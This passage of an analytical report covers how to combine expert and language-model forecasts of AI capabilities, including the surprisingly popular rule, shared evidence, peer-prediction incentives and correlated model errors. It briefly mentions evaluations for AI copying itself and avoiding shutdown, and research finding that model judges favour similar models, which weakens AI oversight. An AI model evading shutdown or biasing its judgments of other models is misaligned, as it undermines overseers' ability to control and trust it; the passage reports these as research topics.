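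The art prices show how the rule can correct a shared bias. People know that most works of art are cheap, so they hesitate to call one expensive. An average professional had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a $100,000 work was priced above $30,000, but the majority of professionals got this right only 10% of the time. The rule lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

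The rule reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia. The trivia participants usually predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

The choice of questions also favoured the rule. Every statement about capitals named the state's largest city, which people easily mistake for the capital. The researchers picked trivia questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. A survey on AI capabilities may contain fewer questions on which an informed minority knows better. Lehmann also points out that majority voting is a weak benchmark, because forecasters usually combine probabilities. According to Lehmann, Wilkening and colleagues (2022) confirmed the original results, but in their own study the rule had no significant advantage over majority or confidence-weighted voting.

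Rilling compared several pivoting methods on data from 12 experiments. The table shows how much each method reduced the typical error (root mean squared error) relative to the simple average.

| Task | Minimal pivoting | Neutral pivoting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a biased coin lands heads, with some people seeing extra flips | 16% | 27% |
| General knowledge, five levels of difficulty | 4–14% | 8–25% |
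| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured meals | 5% | 9% |
| Basketball games | 1–2% | 1–3% |

Pivoting helped most in the coin experiment, which was designed to match the theory, and least with basketball, the only task that involved predicting future events. Lehmann notes a similar decline across Palley and Soll's own studies, although their basketball participants knew so little that they barely beat chance. Palley and Soll also found that minimal pivoting worked better for coins with a true probability near 50% than for those near 0% or 100%, so it could be less useful for capabilities that almost everyone considers very likely or very unlikely.

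### Tests on future events

Lee, Danileiko and Vi (2018), in *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games*, used the surprisingly popular rule to predict 256 American football games. The rule originally seemed to do well among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, though not as well as a majority vote. They later reported a coding error in the results for that group (*Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"*), so the original figures aren't reliable.

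*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. Students predicted 216 football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and basketball fans and students predicted 465 basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions alongside that of FiveThirtyEight, a website that used statistical models.

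| Group | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
| Football, high scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 77.3 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 86.4 |
| Elections, high scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
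| Basketball, all participants | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The rule did slightly better than majority voting among people who had shown that they knew the subject. It correctly predicted two or three more football games, three or four more elections and six or seven more basketball games. These differences could easily be due to chance, and Rutchick and colleagues say their statistical tests had very little power to detect them. The rule did much worse than majority voting among people who merely claimed to know about politics, so a survey team shouldn't let experts select themselves for this purpose.

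A real advantage is hard to detect even when the theory is correct. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 30 rational respondents and 50 questions, the rule was significantly better than majority voting only about 40% of the time. A small advantage also has limited practical use if other methods do better. For example, Wang and colleagues found that minimal pivoting was less reliable than selecting forecasters by peer-based scores.

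Newer work gives little reason to expect better results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) applied the surprisingly popular rule to answers from language models and found that it did worse than a majority vote. The dataset in *SP-Rank* (2026), which contains people's rankings with secondary information, should make it easier to test versions of the rule for ranked answers. Neither paper concerns experts' forecasts of AI.

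### The scaling question in the 2022 survey

In the 2022 survey of language researchers, far fewer respondents than predicted agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore that scaling is not enough. Most respondents also gave that answer, so the rule picks the same answer as a majority vote here and, at most, gives a further reason to believe it.

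The gap between researchers' actual and predicted opinions helps find a better group answer only if it reflects private knowledge. For example, many researchers may have seen larger models keep failing at problems they understood well, without realising how many colleagues had seen the same thing. They would then disagree with the statement while expecting others to find it more convincing.

The gap could also exist only because scaling enthusiasts are more visible in public than sceptics. In that case, it would provide no evidence about scaling itself.

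The two explanations can produce the same answers. In this invented example, scaling is not enough, but 20% of researchers agree that it is enough, and the average prediction of that share is 39%.

| | Private knowledge | Loud voices |
|---|---|---|
| Share who agree | 20% | 20% |
| Share predicted by those who agree | 68% | 68% |
| Share predicted by those who disagree | 32% | 32% |
| Share who would agree if scaling were enough | 80% | 20% |

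In the first column, researchers initially think the statement is as likely to be true as false, and their predictions follow from Bayes' rule. In the second, opinions have nothing to do with whether scaling is enough. Researchers who like the idea mostly hear from others who like it, while the rest hear from a more mixed group. The columns differ only in how many researchers would agree if scaling were enough. A survey can't measure that because only one of the two states is real, so the team couldn't tell the explanations apart even with every respondent's answers.

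The other survey statements don't settle the question. Respondents' errors about benchmarks and linguistics would also make sense if advocates of scale were unusually visible. But researchers who had seen large models fail might have changed their minds about all these subjects at once. Some of the gap may also come from respondents guessing near the middle or from enthusiasts not answering the survey.

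A team could learn more by repeating the exercise with statements it can check within a year or two, such as that a larger model trained in the same way will pass a particular test. If researchers overestimate support for optimistic statements that prove true as often as for ones that prove false, loud voices are the better explanation. If they mostly overestimate support for the false ones, the gap on the scaling question would deserve some weight.

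## When experts share the same evidence

AI experts read many of the same papers, try the same models and follow the same benchmarks. Most of the methods described so far assume conditional independence, so they ignore this overlap. If experts share much of their evidence, a whole panel can be wrong together and nobody can tell from the answers. Paying experts to match their peers can also lead them to withhold what they know individually, and experts whose starting assumptions differ from their colleagues' may earn more by lying.

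### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Suppose 300 experts forecast the score that the best AI model will get on a benchmark next year. Each forecast is typically off by 10 points, so the errors have a variance of 100. Part of each error is specific to that expert, and part is shared by the whole panel, perhaps because everyone has read the same optimistic report. If the shared part accounts for 20% of the variance, any two experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2.

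Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the individual errors but leaves the common one. The variance of the average forecast's error is

20 + 80/300 = 20.3,

so the average is typically off by 4.5 points. Five experts with completely independent errors would do about as well, because their average would have a variance of 100/5 = 20.

In general, if n experts' errors have a correlation of r, the effective sample size, or the number of independent experts who would give an equally accurate average, is

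n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 300 experts and a correlation of 0.2, this is 300/60.8 = 4.9.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 300 experts | Limit for a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 300 | None |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The survey team can't detect this correlation from the answers to a single question, because the common error moves every answer by the same amount. In the example, the answers would have a standard deviation of 8.9 points. A team that assumed independence would divide 8.9 by the square root of 300 and estimate the average's typical error at about half a point, when it is almost nine times as large.

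To estimate the correlation, the team must compare the errors of individuals with the error of their average on many questions with known outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offers a rough comparison, since 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but found no evidence that it beat a formula that extended the current trend. This would be expected if the median had removed the individual errors and left a shared one. However, the formula also had an advantage, because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

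Recruiting experts from different fields can help. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.3 within a field and 0.1 between fields. A panel of 300 from one field is worth 3.3 independent experts, whereas 75 from each of four fields are worth 6.6. Even a panel of four, one from each field, is worth 3.1.

This only works if people in different fields use different evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that LEAP's four professional groups gave similar forecasts. The groups may have reached those forecasts independently, which would be reassuring, or they may all have read the same things.

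Experts also learn from one another. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk of an AI catastrophe and asked which future events would change their minds. For both sides, one of the most informative events was their own peers changing their minds. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. Responding this way would be sensible for each participant, but it would make their later errors more alike.

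### Why a shared mistake is invisible in the answers

A survey team can introduce a shared error itself. When LEAP asked experts to forecast the share of US working hours assisted by generative AI, it told them the historical share was 2%. Murphy and colleagues explain that the 2% came from an early version of a study, and that a newer version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the figure they saw but only about four times the newer midpoint. If they thought in multiples of the current level, most of them may have forecast about half as much as they would have with the newer figure, but there is no way to tell from their answers.

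Peer-based scores can't show whether a report that every expert relies on is right. The same text would lead the experts to give the same answers and make the same predictions about each other whether the report was right or wrong. A formula that uses only those answers and predictions would therefore produce the same scores in both cases.

Under the Bayesian truth serum, for example, experts who all give the same answer and predict that everyone will give it each score zero, whether the answer is right or wrong.

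Surrogate scoring rules can even give false reassurance, because they estimate experts' error rates from how often the experts agree. In the earlier example, models will reach 20% of the thresholds in a survey, and each expert says "yes" about 70% of those and 20% of the others. Suppose all the experts now copy their answers from one report with the same error rates. Any one expert still says "yes" on 30% of questions, but any two or three experts now also all say "yes" on 30%. From these figures, the method calculates

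a + b = (0.30 − 0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 − 0.30²) = 1,

ab = (0.30 × 0.30 − 0.30²) / (0.30 − 0.30²) = 0,

where a and b are again the chances that an expert says "yes" when the truth is yes and when it is no. It therefore concludes that a is 100% and b is zero. In other words, the experts never make mistakes.

Errors in a benchmark can mislead everyone who forecasts scores on it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. In June 2026, it released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Some of these errors may have been too small to affect a model's score. But a forecaster who had used the 10% figure to judge how high scores could go would probably have been wrong, as would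 everyone else who had relied on Epoch AI's estimate.

A team can look for such problems by asking experts which sources influenced them most. Suppose 240 of the 300 experts relied on one report whose estimate is 20 points too high, and the other 60 relied on their own tests, which are right on average. The panel's average forecast is then 16 points too high, and the combined results don't show why. If the team separates the experts by source, it will see a 20-point gap between the groups and can investigate the report.

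LEAP already collects some of this information. In its first three surveys, experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts, or about 92 words per explanation. A team could search these explanations for the sources they mention. But experts don't always know where an idea came from, and ten articles may all repeat the same press release. If every expert relied on the flawed report, the team would have no other group to compare them with, though it would at least know which report to check.

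### Experts' record on AI benchmarks

The participants in the 2022 tournament mostly erred in the same direction about AI. They forecast scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (knowledge of many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). They also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

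| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. More plausibly, the outcomes had a common cause, and most participants made one large mistake about the pace of AI progress. The formula for effective sample size applies to questions as well as to people. If the errors on four benchmarks have a correlation of 0.6, the team gets about as much information from the four benchmarks as from 1.4 independent questions.

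Experts and superforecasters were both too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and direct air capture to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide as it did. In each case, the two groups were wrong in the same direction despite their different backgrounds, so scoring each group against the other would not have revealed the error.

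LEAP's experts also underestimated AI more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

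That result is less dramatic than it sounds. According to a comment below the institute's post, the test had only 15 problems. When the survey began, the best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and the chance is higher that one of several such models would. The problems also change over time, so later scores could be lower, although the institute says the question will now resolve at 33% or more. Not everyone on the panel expected slow progress, and a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60% by 2030.

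LEAP's median expert forecast a FrontierMath score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%, but on different problems. LEAP's report specifies Tiers 1–3 when it gives the share of experts who expected a score of at least 90% (23%). OpenAI's score is for Tier 4, a separate set of 43 problems that are harder than the 295 in the lower tiers. A model that can solve nearly all of Tier 4 has very probably passed 75% on the easier problems too, and Todd's figure of 94% for September 2026 supports this. If so, models passed the experts' median forecast more than three years early.

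Some of this difference may come from the benchmark. The experts made their forecasts in 2025, when many of the problems still contained errors, and a model can't score well on a problem with a wrong answer key. Scores on the corrected version aren't fully comparable with the scores the experts were asked to predict.

These results also don't show that experts were wrong because they had read the same things, since progress may have been faster than anyone could reasonably have expected from the evidence at the time. Either way, the agreement between experts and superforecasters was no sign that their forecasts were too low.

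### How rewards for matching peers hide private evidence

When experts have both shared and private evidence, a reward for matching peers makes them rely too much on the shared evidence. In the earlier model of reciprocal scoring, experts cared about both the truth and a prize for being close to the others. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed the same trade-off among people in an economy who each see a public signal and a private one.

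Suppose a published report suggests that the best model will score 40% on a benchmark, and an expert's own tests suggest 60%. If the two are equally precise, meaning that their errors have the same variance, she weights them equally and expects a score of 50%.

Let m be the share of her reward that depends on matching her colleagues, and suppose they all give their own tests a weight of w and the report a weight of 1 − w. Their test results differ but should average out to the truth, which she thinks is 50%. She therefore expects their average forecast to be 40 + 10w. Her best forecast is

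(1 − m) × 50 + m × (40 + 10w).

If she uses the same weights as everyone else, she will forecast 40 + 20w. In equilibrium the two expressions are equal, which gives

w = (1 − m) / (2 − m).

When none of the reward depends on matching, w is one half, and when 80% of it does, w falls to 0.2/1.2, or one sixth. The table compares her forecast with that of a colleague whose tests suggest 20%.

| Share of the reward for matching | Weight on private tests | Forecast if tests suggest 60% | Forecast if tests suggest 20% | Gap |
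|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| 50% | 1/3 | 46.7% | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
| 80% | 1/6 | 43.3% | 36.7% | 6.7 points |
| 90% | 1/11 | 41.8% | 38.2% | 3.6 points |
| All | 0 | 40% | 40% | None |

At 80%, the experts' reported forecasts are spread only a third as widely as their actual beliefs. A team that saw these forecasts would conclude that the experts largely agreed.

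The weight on private evidence falls so far because each expert thinks about what the others think. The expert whose tests suggest 60% believes the score will be 50%. She expects her colleagues to believe 45% on average, halfway between the published 40% and her own estimate of 50%. She expects them to think that others believe 42.5%, and each further step brings the figure closer to 40%. Morris and Shin stress that this can happen even when everyone is rational.

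If the reward depends only on matching, people do best by reporting what everyone knows. Lehmann illustrates this with a game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better by writing "lynx", because her partner probably won't know the species.

The reward also magnifies the effect of any mistake in the published report on the experts' forecasts. If the true score will be 60%, honest forecasts average 50% and forecasts under an 80% matching reward average 43.3%. Adding more experts doesn't correct this, because averaging cancels only the errors in their private tests.

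A public report could even make individual forecasts less accurate. In the model, when 80% of the reward is for matching, this happens if the report is less than 60% as precise as one expert's own tests. A survey team that pays for matching should therefore be careful about the background figures it shows to everyone, such as LEAP's 2%.

Karger and colleagues recommend large, open teams, which reduce this problem by spreading private discoveries. But the whole team then shares evidence that used to be private, and a persuasive teammate's mistake can spread in the same way.

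Multiplying the reported spread by three would undo the compression, but the team can't work out that factor because it doesn't know how much the experts care about the truth compared with the prize, or how precise their private evidence is. It is much simpler to collect the experts' own forecasts separately, as the 2022 tournament did.

### When experts start from different assumptions

Experts who share the same evidence don't always agree. In theory, perfectly rational people with a common prior will end up agreeing if they keep exchanging opinions. For the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 participants who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and they had eight weeks to exchange opinions. At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end,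 the figures were 20% and 0.12%, even though each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute traces part of the disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. In the two-state model, an expert who initially gives the strong state a 25% probability needs two favourable signals to raise it above 50%, whereas one who starts at 0.10% needs nine.

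These participants were chosen because they disagreed, and their dispute was about catastrophe rather than capability. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. A survey about that threshold might find no separate schools of thought. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450.

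The Bayesian truth serum can reward a lone expert with an unusual prior for lying, and the problem is worse when whole schools of experts have different priors. Suppose 80 of 100 experts belong to a mainstream school that initially sees a 50% chance that the evidence for a capability is strong. The other 20 are sceptics who initially put that chance at 10%. As before, an expert's signal is favourable 70% of the time if the evidence is strong and 30% of the time if it is weak, whichever school she belongs to. The team asks each expert whether her own tests were favourable and what share of the panel will report favourable tests.

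Everyone knows how the signals work, so their predictions follow from Bayes' rule. Mainstream experts predict 58% after a favourable signal and 42% after an unfavourable one, while sceptics predict 38% and 32%. If everyone reports honestly and the shares are close to what the model predicts, the scores are as follows.

| | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer "favourable" | 70% | 30% |
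| Geometric mean of the predicted shares | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Information score for "favourable" | +0.360 | −0.369 |
| Information score for "unfavourable" | −0.497 | +0.239 |

A sceptic with a favourable signal raises her probability of strong evidence from 10% to 20.6%. Her expected information score is

0.206 × 0.360 + 0.794 × (−0.369) = −0.22 for answering "favourable",

0.206 × (−0.497) + 0.794 × 0.239 = +0.09 for answering "unfavourable".

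She does better by lying, because she still thinks the evidence is probably weak. All the other experts do best by being honest, including the sceptics with unfavourable signals.

If all the sceptics with favourable signals respond in this way, every sceptic will answer "unfavourable", and once everyone expects this, none of them gains by switching back. When the evidence is strong, the team will see 56 of the 80 mainstream experts and none of the 20 sceptics report favourable tests, although about 14 of the sceptics also had them. The payments therefore make the two schools appear to disagree about the evidence too, even though their evidence is the same.

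The team could score each school separately and ask experts to predict only the answers of their own school. Experts in each school would then share a prior. A sceptic with a favourable signal would expect a score of +0.05 for answering honestly and −0.11 for lying. However, with only 20 sceptics, the share of favourable answers would typically vary by about 10 percentage points by chance, so the scores would be very noisy. The team would also have to identify the schools in advance. And if everyone in a school has made the same mistake, comparing them only with each other makes it harder to notice.

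A yes-or-no question about the capability avoids this lie but still hides evidence, because experts with different signals can honestly give the same answer. Suppose the threshold will be reached if the evidence is strong, and experts say "yes" if they think this is more likely than not. A sceptic will say "no" whatever her tests showed, because her probability is at most 21%. A mainstream expert will say "no" only if her tests were unfavourable.

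Forecasts of AI timelines have a similar ambiguity. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to forecast faster progress on benchmarks. But it adds that someone can expect a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. It calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that such AI is decades away. Two experts who both answer "not by 2030" may therefore disagree about what models will score next year. The team could tell them apart by also asking for benchmark forecasts.

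### Coordinating on a cheap cue

Experts can also share evidence that is easy to obtain but of little use for answering the question. The original method can reward them for relying on it, as in the earlier example of graders who judge an essay only by its writing style. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that the problem is much more general.

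Some peer prediction methods work for any panel of three or more experts and don't require the organiser to know how signals are distributed. Each expert can either study the question properly, which takes effort, or report a cue that takes none. The organiser sees only the reports. If the cue follows the same statistical pattern as the careful judgments, the organiser can't tell them apart and has to pay the same for both. The experts are then all better off using the cue, because they save the effort. Every such method therefore has some situation in which all the experts would prefer an uninformative equilibrium to the honest one.

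Experts can score higher by following a shared cue than by answering honestly, even before counting the effort they save. Correlated agreement, which deducts for matches between answers to unrelated questions, gives two honest experts 8 points per question in the earlier example. Suppose they instead say "yes" whenever a threshold appeared in a recent newspaper headline, which happens for 30% of the questions. Their answers match 100% of the time on the same question and 58% of the time on different ones, so they earn 42 points per question. The share of "yes" answers is still 30%, so the only unusual thing the organiser sees is a high level of agreement.

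AI experts could do this without agreeing to it beforehand. If each is short of time and expects the others to base their answers on a well-known company's announcement, she can do the same.

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose checking some of the answers against a trusted source, such as a teaching assistant's grade for a student essay. For the unchecked answers, they compare a peer-prediction payment with a flat fee.

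Suppose careful work costs an expert $10 and earns her $100 more than the cue if someone checks her answer. With a flat fee for unchecked answers, careful work pays if the chance of a check is at least 10%. Now suppose that unchecked answers earn a peer-based payment instead, and that an expert who works carefully while everyone else uses the cue loses $20 of it. If p is the chance of a check, she needs

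100p ≥ 10 + 20(1 − p),

so the team has to check at least 25% of the answers to be sure of breaking up the coordination. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly natural conditions, none of the general-purpose methods they knew of needs fewer checks than a flat fee does, if the honest equilibrium is to be the best one for everyone. When outcomes are available for even a few questions, a peer-based payment can therefore make things worse.

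A survey on AI capabilities could check experts' forecasts on questions that resolve soon, but the experts would know which questions those are. An expert knows that the team will check her forecast for next year's benchmark but not her forecast for 2040, so she can research the first and base the second on headlines. Peer grading avoids this problem because teaching assistants can check any essay, so a student has to grade them all carefully.

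Resolved questions can still show that a panel tends to err in a particular direction, as they did for the 2022 tournament. They may be much less useful for judging which school is right in the long run. The participants in the 2023 project looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their views about catastrophe the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to only 21.5.

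For questions about capabilities, the team could check a random sample of answers. It might ask whether AI outperforms professionals in each of 200 occupations today, then pay for a thorough comparison in ten chosen at random. Each answer would have a 5% chance of being checked, so if careful work on an answer costs an expert $10, it would have to earn the expert at least $200 more when that answer is checked. With that payment, experts would have a reason to investigate every occupation, since they couldn't predict which ones would be checked. The comparisons could also expose an error that the whole panel shared. They wouldn't test the experts' forecasts for 2040, but those forecasts would at least start from a better account of what AI can already do.

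## When the forecasters are language models

A survey team can also put its questions to language models cheaply. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a study that cost about $20 to $30 and included three models' forecasts on 568 questions. However, models probably share even more evidence than human experts do. Competing companies train on much of the same public text, tune their models in similar ways and sometimes train one model on another's outputs, so the models' errors tend to coincide.

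Running one model many times is not the same as consulting many experts. Suppose a model gives a capability threshold a 12% chance of being reached on average, and its answers typically vary by 4 points from run to run. After 100 runs, the team knows the model's average answer to within about half a point. But if the evidence supports 30%, that average is still 18 points too low.

Copies also distort peer-based scores. In a panel of eight copies of one model plus two other models, a copy's randomly chosen peer is another copy seven times out of nine. The team can avoid this by comparing each model only with models from other developers, but that doesn't remove errors shared by models from different developers.

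### Sixteen models on the chance of AGI

In *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (December 2024) reported 16 models' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2030. They chose the models that ranked highest in July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The median estimate was 12.5%. Reka-Core gave the lowest, at 3%, and GPT-4o gave the highest, at 47.6%. Newer models have since replaced all 16, so the forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

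Such a wide range doesn't show that the models had independent evidence. Some of it may be chance variation between runs, which a team could measure by asking each model the same question many times and applying the law of total variance. The range also doesn't rule out a shared error, which would move all 16 forecasts in the same direction.

Davide and colleagues point out that the median is close to the result of a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. But the two dates are three years apart, and the models may have learned from articles about that survey or earlier ones. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right.

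The models also rated all 16 forecasts, including their own, on a fixed list of criteria. The ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement. The highest-rated forecaster was pplx-70b-online, which ranked last of the 16 on Chatbot Arena, and the lowest-rated was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which ranked third. The ratings may reflect a forecasting skill that Chatbot Arena doesn't measure, a style of answer that the models tend to rate highly, or both.

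Raters can agree closely because they all respond to the quality of the forecasts, or because they share a taste unrelated to quality. Two hypothetical panels of 16 raters could show the same level of agreement for these different reasons. In one, 79% of the variance in individual ratings comes from forecast quality. In the other, only 9% comes from quality and 70% comes from a shared taste, perhaps for long answers. The remaining 21% in each panel is individual noise.

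| | Raters recognise quality | Raters share a taste |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from quality | 79 | 9 |
| Variance from shared taste | 0 | 70 |
| Variance from individual noise | 21 | 21 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Correlation of the average rating with quality | 0.99 | 0.33 |

Adding raters with the same taste would reduce only the noise. The table also treats 0.79 as the agreement between individual raters, but another common version of the coefficient measures the reliability of the raters' average. If 0.79 were the reliability of the average of 16 raters, the agreement between individual raters would be only about 0.19.

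Models seem to favour answers from models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

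Using judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on questions about whether one statement follows from another. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges.

### How often models make the same mistake

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a different set of questions, most with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

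Sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only 2 percentage points in the first dataset and 7 in the second. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

Overlap like this can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

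Language models' forecasts are also very similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging the probabilities hardly improved on a typical model's score. Much of that similarity could be legitimate, because any sensible forecaster knows which teams are stronger.

Spiro measured errors instead of forecasts, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the three models. This sounds like strong evidence of shared misconceptions, but much of it comes from how Spiro defines an error, as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster has a large error in the same direction. Suppose 40% of events happen and two people guess at random, with probabilities that average 40% and have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors will have a correlation of

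0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86,

although their forecasts have nothing in common. Better evidence of a shared bias is that all three of Spiro's models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average.

A panel of different models still has some value. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) looked for the best way to allocate five forecasts per question among models, using questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best allocation used four models, even though the leading models' forecasts were highly correlated.

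### Whether the overlap grows with capability

Several studies find that more capable models share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, they found that the overlap in mistakes rose with capability. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, so tuning may be part of the cause. Kim and colleagues also found more overlap between accurate models, even after accounting for developer and architecture.

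Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had six leading models judge which of two answers was better. They were right 89% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.44, which makes the six worth about 1.9 independent judges. The correlation was about the same between models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). It was only 0.07 between the leading models and weaker open-weight models.

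Some of this overlap may come from errors in the tests, which could make the best models look more alike than they are. If 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, two models that never make a mistake will both lose marks on exactly those questions, and will usually give the same "wrong" answer. This effect is harder to see in less accurate models because they also make many real mistakes.

The measured overlap also depends on how chance agreement is estimated. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that researchers can reach different conclusions from the same answers if they choose a different baseline, or a different set of models and questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models on ten benchmarks and found only modest excess agreement on wrong answers, averaging between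 about 0.09 and 0.17 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. But they estimated chance agreement from the other models' mistakes, so an error that nearly every model makes counts mostly as chance. Their baseline helps find pairs of models that are unusually alike, but a peer-based score rewards every shared error, including those the baseline removes.

### How a score rewards a common error

The 60% agreement rate that Kim and colleagues measured is high enough for a shared mistake to score better than the correct answer. Suppose a hard question has four options, and 30% of the models on a panel answer it correctly. If the other 70% spread their answers evenly, each wrong option gets about 23%, and the correct answer is still the most popular.

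Now suppose that two models that are both wrong agree 60% of the time, because one wrong option is more tempting than the other two. If those two are equally tempting, about 75.5% of the wrong answers must be for the most tempting option, since

0.755² + 2 × 0.1225² = 0.60.

That option therefore gets 0.70 × 75.5% = 53% of all answers. The table shows what a model would earn under correlated agreement, which subtracts the rate at which answers to unrelated questions match. This rate is 25% if the correct answer is equally likely to be in any of the four positions.

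| | Wrong answers spread evenly | Wrong answers agree 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Models that give the correct answer | 30% | 30% |
| Models that give the most common wrong answer | 23% | 53% |
| Reward for the correct answer | 5 points | 5 points |
| Reward for the most common wrong answer | −2 points | 28 points |

If mistakes are spread evenly, the correct answer scores highest as long as more than 25% of the panel gives it. At the measured agreement rate of 60%, more than 43% must give it. That rate is an average over many questions and pairs of models, so the threshold will be higher on some questions and lower on others. A developer who trained a model on this score would teach it the common mistake on every question where the share of correct answers is below the threshold.

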